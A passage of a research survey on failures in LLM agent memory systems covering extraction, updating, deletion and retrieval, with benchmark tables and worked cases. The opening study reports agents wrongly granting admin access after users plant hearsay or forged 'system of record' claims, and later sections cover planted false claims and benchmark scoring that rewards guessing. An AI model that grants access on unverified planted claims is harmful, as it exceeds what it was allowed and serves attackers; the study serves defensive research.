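|---|---|---|---|---|---|
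| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rate of 81% means the agent wrongly granted every request that admin clearance would cover. How certain the claim sounded mattered much more than its source. The word "reportedly" was an exception, because four of the five models treated it like a flat statement.

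Kwon then compared mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, with a store that keeps each message verbatim. Both products rewrote the remark about Alice as a standalone fact every time. Keeping the user's wording changed only Sonnet's behavior. The other four models still wrongly granted 72% of requests, the same rate as with mem0.

The five phrasings used to test the products express no doubt, although Kwon calls the original remarks hedged. One is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The products removed the sign that this was somebody's passing remark. A small test of Zep, which stores facts as a graph, provides better evidence of lost doubt. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement in 11 of 12 cases, though it never did so with "probably".

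The extracting model can preserve a user's uncertainty if instructed to. When Kwon told it to keep hedges, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted normally on claims users stated confidently. *Belief Memory* (2026) prompts the model to include qualifiers and a probability with each entry. Recording uncertainty in a separate field may not be enough, though. When Kwon attached an "unverified" tag to mem0's confident entries, the five models still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests. The three models given access to a reliable staff directory made no wrong grants.

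These scenarios are small and constructed, and most involve one fictional employee, so they can't show how often harm results in ordinary use when a stored memory leaves out doubt about a claim. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, so current models may be harder to mislead.

### Measuring each step with HaluMem

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to score extraction, updating and answering separately. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, and wrote a separate answer key for each task:

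- For extraction, the key is the set of facts that the system should add, $G^{\text{ext}} = \{m_i\}$.
- For updating, it is a set of pairs, $G^{\text{upd}} = \{m^{\text{old}} \to m^{\text{new}}\}$, each giving a fact before and after it changed.
- For answering, it is a correct answer $y_j^*$ to each question $q_j$.

The Medium version has 14,948 facts and 3,467 questions, with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The Long version has the same facts and questions, but adds unrelated material until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

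In the table, recall is the percentage of listed facts that the system extracted, and accuracy is the percentage of its entries that were correct, with half credit for partly correct ones. GPT-4o graded the results. Zep has no function for listing a session's entries, so its extraction could not be scored.

| Version | System | Recall | Accuracy | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Unanswered |
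|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Medium | Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Medium | Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Medium | MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Medium | Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Medium | Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
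| Long | Mem0 | 3.2 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 54.6 |
| Long | Mem0-Graph | 2.2 | 41.3 | 1.5 | 98.4 | 32.4 | 21.8 | 45.7 |
| Long | Memobase | 6.2 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 95.4 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Long | MemOS | 81.9 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 34.5 | 64.4 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| Long | Supermemory | 53.0 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 82.4 | 53.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Long | Zep | – | – | 37.4 | 62.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 | 27.3 |

Every system with a recall score except MemOS missed more than half of the facts on Medium. HaluMem and MemOS share several authors. Most systems also missed most of the updates, partly because a system can't update a fact it never extracted. Some updates may also have been counted as missed because the grader looked for each new version only among the ten closest entries. Newer systems do better. MOSAIC, described in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), reached 90.7% recall,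 83.3% correct updates and 70.8% correct answers on Long.

Mem0 extracted almost nothing on HaluMem-Long, yet it gave slightly fewer wrong answers than on HaluMem-Medium. The additional failures were nearly all unanswered questions, which a user can notice. Its score of 28.1% correct is a poor measure of its memory, because 828 of HaluMem's questions (24%) are about things the user never mentioned, and an agent with an empty store could get them all right by saying that it doesn't know. But an agent that stores almost nothing doesn't always abstain. Memobase's recall was nearly as low, and 29.5% of its answers were wrong.

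### Do early errors reach the answer?

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate during extraction and updating and then spread to the answers. Their results partly support this: on Medium, MemOS has the best recall, updates and answers, and Memobase has the worst. But these systems differ in much more than extraction, and within a single system, better recall doesn't always come with better answers. From Medium to Long, Supermemory's recall rose by more than 11 points while its answer accuracy hardly changed. MemOS's recall rose by 8 points, but its answer accuracy fell by 3.

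Yang and colleagues provide a better test because they changed only the extraction step of one system, ProMem. With a single pass over the conversation, ProMem extracted 54.0% of HaluMem's facts and answered 50.6% of the questions correctly. With extra steps to find missed events and unsupported claims, it extracted 81.4% of the facts and answered 63.4% of the questions correctly. Removing the search for missed events raised the share of unanswered questions from 19.1% to 23.6%. Removing the check for unsupported claims raised the share of wrong answers from 17.4% to 21.4%. This is good evidence that extraction errors affect the answers, and that omissions tend to leave questions unanswered while fabrications tend to make answers wrong.

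Recall is still a poor guide to how much accuracy will drop, because it doesn't reflect which details are needed to answer the questions. When Yang and colleagues stopped attaching details such as times and places to events, recall fell by only half a point, but the share of correct answers fell to 57.8%.

*MemReader* (2026) introduces a family of extraction models. On Medium, its smallest model reached 88.4% recall and 59.5% correct answers. Its best extractor reached 96.6% recall but only 57.0% correct answers, with the same model answering the questions. In both cases, more than 28% of the answers were wrong. False entries may partly explain these errors. The best extractor scored 19.2% on resistance to planted false claims. *MemReader*'s results table marks lower scores as better, but Chen and colleagues define this score as the share of planted claims that a system ignores, so higher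 is better. If *MemReader* used that definition, its best extractor stored about four out of five planted claims, along with nearly all the true facts.

### What verbatim storage saves and costs

Keeping the original conversation avoids having to guess what will matter. It also makes storage faster. On HaluMem-Medium, mem0 took 2,768 minutes to process conversations into memory and only 42 minutes to retrieve from it. Yang and colleagues found that searching the raw conversations gave 74.1% correct answers, compared with 50.7% for facts extracted in one pass, though the extracted memory was about a twelfth of the size.

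The drawbacks appear when the agent answers a question. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of using the same LoCoMo conversations. In one, the agent starts with summaries that link to the original pages, and a small model decides whether to open those pages.

| What the agent reads | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
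| Original pages | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |
| Summaries, then pages if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |

Some of the gain from the original pages may come from extra searching, because the agent could search them for up to three rounds. The combined approach keeps most of the accuracy with about half as many tokens, but it depends on the small model detecting when a summary is inadequate. The model opened the original pages for 71.7% of the questions that needed them. For the rest, the agent answered from the summary even though the missing detail was still in its store.

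## How do stored memories go wrong later?

Keeping the original conversation protects facts from extraction errors, but most memory systems also keep a shorter store that they edit as new conversations arrive. With each edit, the system may remove or alter an entry that is still true, or keep one that has become false.

### A wrong update, step by step

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained models to manage a memory store and published some mistakes that an untrained model made. One comes from a LoCoMo conversation between two friends, Andrew and Audrey:

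1. Andrew says that he has adopted a dog from a shelter. The store gains one entry about the dog, Buddy, and another about their walks together.
2. In a later session, Andrew mentions a second dog. Audrey asks its name, and he says they "ended up going with 'Scout'".
3. Extraction turns this into a new fact about a dog called Scout.
4. The system searches the store for similar entries and finds the two about Buddy.
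5. An LLM compares the new fact with these entries. Its instructions, adapted from mem0's, require it to delete any entry that a new fact contradicts. It takes the different names for a contradiction, deletes both Buddy entries and adds one about Scout.
6. If someone now asks how many dogs Andrew has, the store supports the answer "one". The right answer is two.

Every command in step 5 was valid, and the store looks tidier than before. The model had to infer from only a few short sentences whether Scout had replaced Buddy. The new entry describes Scout only as "a new dog", so extraction may already have dropped the best clue, the word "another".

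In a second, more worrying case, the store recorded that Joanna was allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur. When she said that she wished she could have turtles and that she had just learned she was also allergic to cockroaches, the model replaced this entry with "allergic to turtles and cockroaches". Yan and colleagues point to the loss of two other entries, about her fondness for turtles and pets, but the loss of the fur allergy matters more because an agent using this store could recommend a cat.

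They addressed this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its edits later led to correct answers. The trained model merged the two dogs into one entry and kept Joanna's fur allergy, but it wrongly listed cockroaches as reptiles. With Llama-3.1-8B, the whole trained system scored 62.7 on LoCoMo, compared with 45.7 for mem0. Some of that gain comes from also training the answering model.

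Wrong deletions may be rare. *MemTrace* found that deletions made up only 1% of mem0's changes to its store, and none of the failures it examined came from one. Overwriting is probably a bigger problem. The search in step 4 returns the nearest entries even when none of them is about the same subject, and the model may replace one. This could explain why the small Qwen model overwrote a fact about a car with one about hiking. *Memory-R2* (2026) lists "noisy retrieval-driven overwrites" among the common failures of LLM memory writers, along with lost facts and duplicates. Its instructions allow at most one change per entry and forbid discarding a fact unless the user has explicitly contradicted it.

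An update can also damage an entry by changing its date but not its text, as *MemTrace* found mem0 sometimes did. If a user started a job in March and an update in June changes the entry's date to June, the agent will place the start of the job three months too late. Comparing the text before and after the update would not reveal the error.

### Outdated facts that survive

The opposite mistake is to leave an entry alone when it should change. Most systems tested on HaluMem missed most updates, even though those updates were fairly explicit. People often reveal a change without mentioning the old fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the agent should no longer plan a commute by bike.

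They call this an implicit conflict. An old message supports a belief $v_o$, and a new message $m_n$ makes it false in light of common knowledge $K$:

$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o$$

No message is allowed to state outright that the belief is out of date. In half of the 400 scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user mentions living in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities at a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as the broken leg does with the commute. The conversations run up to 150,000 tokens, and each scenario has three questions. The first is simply whether the old fact still holds. The second takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that the agent can handle well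 only if it applies the change.

The table shows averages across the two kinds of scenario, and all the memory systems in it use GPT-4o-mini. The full history didn't fit in that model's context window, so to test it without a memory system, the researchers removed some unrelated sessions and kept the two relevant ones.

| System | Recognises the change when asked | Rejects the outdated premise | Applies the change unprompted | Overall |
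|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

These scores date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. The large gap between the first two columns shows that Gemini usually detected that the fact was outdated but still went along with it when the user's question assumed it. A user who has forgotten what they told the agent would get no warning.

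In LightMem's logs, when the new information arrived, the system found the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store. For questions with an outdated premise, search returned the new information 77.5% of the time, but the agent still failed in 99% of those cases.

CUPMem is a prototype that Chao and colleagues built to address this. When a new fact arrives, it searches for old entries in related areas of the user's life and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. The answering model is then allowed to rely only on current entries. CUPMem handles false premises very well but does less well on ordinary requests, where Gemini without any memory system scored higher. The same team designed the benchmark and the prototype, and some of the benchmark's scenarios are debatable.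 In one, a user who has settled into life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot in relentless dry heat. The correct answer is supposed to be that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday.

Models can answer less accurately when the store keeps an outdated fact alongside its replacement. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every error repeated the outdated fact. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the "outdated" facts were often true in the real world and the "current"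 ones false. For example, the models had to say that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, when they had presumably learned in training that Beaumarchais did. Both models are also small, so larger ones may behave differently.

When a stored entry becomes outdated, entries that depend on it may be outdated too. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the agent should also reconsider its restaurant suggestions and its assumptions about the user's commute, but it still needs the old address to answer "Where did I live before?" Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore mark entries instead of deleting them. The replaced fact becomes "superseded", an entry that it supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision based on that entry becomes "historical only". In a test with 300 questions, turning off this chain of markings raised the number of wrong answers from 3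 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. The benchmark also supplied the links between entries, whereas a real system would have to infer that the restaurant suggestions depend on the address.

### Stores that need several edits at once

How an agent organises its notes affects how many it must change when something happens. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructMemEval, a benchmark of problems that a person would solve by keeping good notes, such as a family tree or a ledger of shared expenses. The main set has 51 problems with at least 250 messages each.

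In one problem, a user moves from Bali to Montreal. The agent kept a file for the user and one for each acquaintance, and it wrote "neighbor" in the files of Franz and Elif, who live in Bali. When the user moved, the agent updated the user's location but not the other files. Asked who the user's neighbours were now, it would name Franz and Elif along with Marie, who lives in Montreal. Every entry had been true when the agent wrote it. When given advice on how to organise the notes, the agent listed neighbours under each city in the user's own file, so the move required only one edit.

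Advice of this kind raised accuracy on most tasks, so the models could often maintain a good structure but didn't think to create one. It didn't solve the ledgers. There, the agent had to record who paid for what and work out who owed whom at the end. The agent that Shutova and colleagues examined in detail, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made several kinds of error:

- It recorded one €18 round of drinks twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub".
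- It recorded that Alice had bought Bob a €15 sandwich, although the word "sandwich" appears nowhere in the data.
- It merged two separate museum payments into one.

The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but a ledger is only right if every row is. If each update has an independent chance $p$ of going wrong, the chance that $n$ updates leave no error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each update had a 0.5% chance of error, a figure invented for illustration, a ledger would have no errors after 300 updates only 22% of the time. This helps explain why strong models did so badly. The same note-taking system with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on family trees and organisation charts but 16% on ledgers, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored zero on ledgers. The two zero scores come from single runs on 15 problems, so small differences between models mean little. In every case the final balance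 is a plausible sum of money, so a user would have to redo the accounts to find the mistake.

### Facts that a space limit removes

Some agents hold a limited amount of text in active memory and drop whatever looks least useful. Song (2026), in *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, studied facts that matter only because another fact depends on them. Suppose the question is "May Alice delete the encrypted backup?" and the store holds three relevant entries:

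- Alice is assigned to backup bundle M.
- Bundle M maps to clearance N.
- Clearance N permits deletion of the encrypted backup.

The first entry shares a name with the question, and the third shares most of the question's key words. The second shares almost nothing with the question, so a system that ranks entries by similarity will drop it first. The answer depends on the connection that the second entry provided, and searching the remaining entries cannot restore it.

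Song's fix passes some of an entry's relevance to whatever it depends on. If $r_i$ is the similarity of entry $i$ to the question, scaled so that all the scores add up to 1, the new score is

$$I_i = r_i + \sum_{j \to i} r_j$$

where the sum covers every entry $j$ that directly depends on $i$. The clearance rule is highly relevant, so it raises the score of the entry about bundle M.

Song tested this on stores of 20 entries, with room for about twice as much text as the necessary entries contained. When the system measured similarity by shared words, ranking by similarity alone kept the complete chain in 3% of 30 runs, and the new score kept it in 90%. With sentence embeddings, the figures were 23% and 100%. The remaining failures all lost the first link in the chain, which is two steps from the clearance rule, and the rule doesn't help preserve it. In stores of 50 entries, the word-based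 version kept the chain in 73% of runs on the easier task and 33% on the harder one, but the version with embeddings kept it every time.

Real systems face a harder problem than Song's test, which supplied the links between entries. A wrong link can promote an irrelevant entry at the expense of a necessary one. The tested system also knew the question before it chose what to keep, while an agent that clears space between sessions has to choose before it knows the question. No LLM answered the questions, so the experiment shows how easily the fact disappears but not how often an agent would then guess.

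### What repeated rewriting does

Each of the failures so far involves one bad decision, but an agent can also degrade a useful memory through many reasonable-looking revisions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save lessons from completed tasks and rewrite them as they gain experience. These memories hold advice on how to do things, while those in the earlier examples held facts about a user, but the LLM edits both in much the same way.

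The tasks included household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids (ARC-AGI). In the clearest test, the researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show it is the success rate.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from how the model updated its lessons.

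A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time and repeated the process ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. A third of the puzzles were not solved in any run after the first round. This last result is somewhat biased against memory, because the researchers selected puzzles that the model could solve without it. The drop from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't have this problem.

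The researchers then compared rewritten lessons with the simplest alternative, which is to keep the records of past tasks and show them to the agent unchanged. These are the success rates on ALFWorld, with three published methods for writing lessons:

| Model | No memory | Original records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
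| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

Lessons did work better than original records on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from ACE and 66% with the full set of records. But on the ARC-AGI puzzles, agents that could keep a record, delete it or turn it into a lesson mostly kept the records. They generally did better than agents that had to write lessons after every batch, and turning off lesson-writing altogether did not hurt performance.

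Another experiment on the puzzles changed one part of the update process at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

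Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting does the most damage. In their results, however, the influence of old lessons on new ones appears to matter at least as much, because banning rewriting added about 7 points and hiding the old lessons added another 20. Even the best lesson-writing method lost some of what the original records contained.

The lessons went wrong when the model combined puzzles of different kinds, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted its advice too closely to the few examples it had seen. In WebShop, one saved procedure might well have seemed sensible to someone reading it on its own, but it encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing that procedure raised the success rate.

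Stronger models don't avoid the problem entirely. The researchers tested four recent models in a coding agent that managed its own memory while solving the puzzles. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still a net improvement. GLM 5.2 lost its entire gain, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below where it started. An owner who tested the agent near its peak would have concluded that the memory was working.

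### Copies that survive deletion

Keeping original records can make it harder for an agent to forget something when a user asks, because the same information may be in both a record and a summary of it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind HaluMem) measured what remains after a deletion. They hid random codes, presented as private session tokens, in users' conversations and let the system summarise each session. They then deleted the codes and tried to make the agent reveal them.

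Deleting a code only from the original record left it recoverable from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same share as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned record, deleting the summary, or blanking out the code within it each reduced this to zero. A system that deletes only the original could therefore report success while about one code in five remained recoverable.

This part of the study used only 50 conversation histories, and the true figure for personal facts could be quite different. The summaries had already dropped most of the codes, since a random string is much less useful in a summary than a medical condition or an address. The test also counted only exact copies, so it would miss any fact an agent revealed in other words.

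The same gap could undo a correction. If a user asks the agent to forget an old address but the system leaves it in a summary, the agent may use that address again months later.

### Links back to the evidence

If rewriting loses information and original records are too long to read each time, one compromise is to keep both and link them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, WikiTrace, which stores the experience from each past task in three linked layers. The top layer holds up to three short lessons, each with a note of when it applies. These link to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of what the agent did and saw.

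On a new task, the agent receives every lesson and a list of the three most similar past tasks. It is instructed to open the linked records when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails. In a Minecraft crafting task, one lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of a successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the incorrect lesson and failed.

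Lee and colleagues measured the benefits and harms of memory separately. If $B$ is 1 when the agent usually solves a task without memory and $M$ is 1 when it solves the task with memory, then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M=1 \mid B=0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M=0 \mid B=1)$$

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. Adding the links also reduced regression from 6.5% to 4.5%, but made each task about 17% more expensive. Some regression is chance, since rerunning the agent without memory produced a rate of 9.7%.

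Opening the records probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the three text-based environments, WikiTrace also beat the version without links on runs where the agent never opened a record, and the agent reported using fewer lessons on those runs. The instruction to check may have made the agent more sceptical of its memory in general. The records seemed to help most when something had gone wrong. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points when the agent opened them after a failed action, an obstacle or a doubt about a lesson, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

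WikiTrace never edits its lessons after writing them, so the study didn't test whether links can repair a bad update. Links would help with some of the failures described above. A link from Joanna's new allergy entry to the earlier conversation would let the agent recover the information about her fur allergy, if the system kept the old link when it replaced the entry. But in Andrew's case, a link from the Scout entry might lead only to the conversation about Scout, and with the Buddy entries gone, the agent would have no reason to look further.

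Links help even less with outdated facts. If the agent follows the cycling entry to its source, it finds the user saying that they cycle to work every day, which confirms the entry. The user mentioned the broken leg in a different conversation. The agent also has to suspect a problem before it checks the source, and a confident, specific entry gives it little reason to. WikiTrace puts every lesson in the prompt so that the agent can't miss one. A store too large for this would need a search step to choose which entries the agent sees, and the agent can't follow a link on an entry that the search leaves out.

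## What happens when the needed memory does not reach the answer?

An entry can remain accurate through extraction and every later edit and still not help, because the answering model sees only the few entries that the search returns. For example, the store might hold an accurate entry about the user's peanut allergy, but if the search misses it, the agent could still suggest satay with peanut sauce.

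### How search misses an entry that exists

Similarity search measures how close an entry is to the question, not whether the answer depends on it. If $s_i$ is the similarity of entry $i$ to the question, and $s_*$ is the similarity of the entry that the answer needs, the model sees the needed entry only if

$$|\{i : s_i > s_*\}| < k$$

The search finds the needed entry only if fewer than $k$ other entries score higher. It can fail because the needed entry scores too low or because too many others score higher than it does.

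A needed memory often scores low because it is worded differently from the question. "What should I cook for friends on Friday?" shares no important word with "User has a severe peanut allergy." Keyword search, commonly done with BM25, ranks entries by the words they share with the question, so it would give the allergy entry a score at or near zero. Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* points out that they can miss an entry containing the question's exact terms if the rest of the entry is phrased differently.

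Long entries can also be hard to retrieve. An entry usually has a single embedding regardless of length, so an allergy mentioned halfway through a page about a holiday has only a small effect on the embedding. Garg and colleagues found that systems with longer entries could do worse on questions needing several facts at once, and they blamed large memories for "polluting" the embeddings. Giving the memory system a stronger LLM didn't help on most tasks and sometimes lowered accuracy. They suggest that stronger models can write overly long entries.

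Near-duplicates can crowd out the entry that matters. Suppose the user has talked about Friday dinners in six sessions and the store has an entry for each. If the search returns only the top $k = 5$ entries, these can fill every place, even though the second to fifth add almost nothing to the first. The allergy entry, ranked seventh, then never reaches the model. A store that only adds entries is presumably more prone to this, unless its search skips near-duplicates.

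A question that depends on several entries is harder still, because all of them must rank in the top $k$. In one of Garg and colleagues' tasks, a user mentions in separate conversations that they like fedoras for a classic look, beanies for cold days and bucket hats for sunny weekends. Later they ask which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. Most of the systems failed to retrieve the full set of preferences. An answer that lists two of the three hats looks complete, so the user may not notice the omission.

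Sometimes the entries form a chain. One example has three:

- Carlos loves it when the afternoon is rainy.
- On wet afternoons he makes banana bread.
- Whenever he makes banana bread, he shares cheerful photos online.

When asked what Carlos ends up doing on the afternoons he adores, the system retrieved the first entry and one about a woman named Priyanka, who wears bright scarves on foggy mornings. The model had to choose from five options and picked "back up files". This case resembles Song's example of Alice and the encrypted backup, except that all the links were still in the store.

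The obvious remedy is to increase $k$. Garg and colleagues raised it from 5 to 20, which helped with questions like the one about hats, partly because a larger set includes more of the preferences by chance. It helped much less on the other tasks. It also did some harm when a question named a person with no information in the store, because the search returned more profiles of other people. The model sometimes said that it didn't remember the person, then described somebody else's habits.

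Changing how the store is organised also involves a tradeoff. StructMem, which stores facts as a graph of linked people and things, did well on chains like Carlos's but very badly on questions like the one about hats. Mem0, which stores short, separate facts, showed the opposite pattern.

### Related entries without the deciding condition

A search can also return entries about the right person and habit that omit the detail needed to answer the question. In Garg and colleagues' example, the user's friend Amara writes postcards to an old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The user is at a coastal resort far from that town and asks whether Amara would write one now. The search returned the entry about "certain visits to places" and another about her collection of postcards from places she loves.

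The model answered, "Maybe — she does sometimes, but not every trip." The correct answer is no. Garg and colleagues report that the store contained enough information to recover the hometown condition, so they count this as a retrieval failure.

"Maybe" is a fair reading of those two entries. The first implies a condition but doesn't give it, and the second links postcards with travel, so a resort seems like a plausible place to write one. If the search had returned nothing, the model would have had no basis for an answer about Amara. Extraction also contributed to the failure by producing the vague phrase "certain visits to places". If it had kept the hometown in the same entry as the habit, this search would have found both.

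Related entries can also mislead the model. Eldon does a private victory jig whenever the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. When the user asked whether he would do the jig after a thumbs-up in a meeting, the search returned an entry about the guildmaster's rare thumbs-ups and another about apprentices teasing Eldon for his modesty, but not the one about the jig. The model answered "Unlikely", explaining that a showy dance would be out of character for a modest man. This explanation is sensible and based on a real memory, so a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

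### Why the model answers anyway

When the search returns nothing, the model can answer from general knowledge. In another of Garg and colleagues' examples, a user had claimed that fortune cookies originated in Los Angeles. When later asked where they originated, the system retrieved no memories, and the model answered San Francisco. That may be the better answer, but it differs from what the user had said, and the reply doesn't indicate that it came from the model's training rather than the conversation.

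The model's guess may have been stored as a memory. For an unrelated question about the colour of blood, the system retrieved a single entry, which stated that San Francisco was the birthplace of fortune cookies in almost the same words as the model's earlier answer. However, Garg and colleagues describe a test procedure in which questions don't change the memory store.

When an agent is missing a personal fact, it falls back on general knowledge and assumes whatever is typical. Most people aren't allergic to peanuts, so an agent that loses allergy entries and plans menus for a typical guest will seem to work well for most users.

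Prompts can encourage guessing too. The prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* includes an instruction to admit when the memories are insufficient, "but still try your best based on what's available". The prompt for the no-memory comparison also includes an instruction to try, but it supplies an exact sentence for the model to use if it can't answer. The model therefore had clearer permission to abstain when it had no memories than when it had five useless ones.

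#### Training and scoring

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to the way developers train and test models. The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns how probable different texts are. Kalai and colleagues relate the mistakes in its output to its performance on a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid or an error. Half of the statements in this task are valid and half are random errors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The base model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

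$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are.

For the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training data, one date is valid and 364 are errors, ignoring leap years. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it rejects all of them, including the right one, and gets half of the task wrong. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the bound implies that at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, of the dates it produces will be wrong. This is obvious for one birthday, but the bound holds for any base model and any kind of statement. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told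 it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A user's private facts are much like that birthday. If the right entry doesn't reach the prompt, the model has no pattern to infer them from.

Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, and a model that always did so would make no errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining for any $p$ above zero. They compare two otherwise identical models, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher.

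Suppose instead that a wrong answer cost $c$ points. Guessing would then pay only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues want changes like this in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the scores that reward guessing.

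They identify an incentive to guess but don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. Their argument still fits memory benchmarks well. The usual LoCoMo score leaves out the questions that call for abstention, so a developer who tunes an agent to that score has no reason to make it abstain. Related entries also raise $p$, since a guess about Amara informed by two postcard entries is more likely to earn a point than a guess based on nothing.

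#### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

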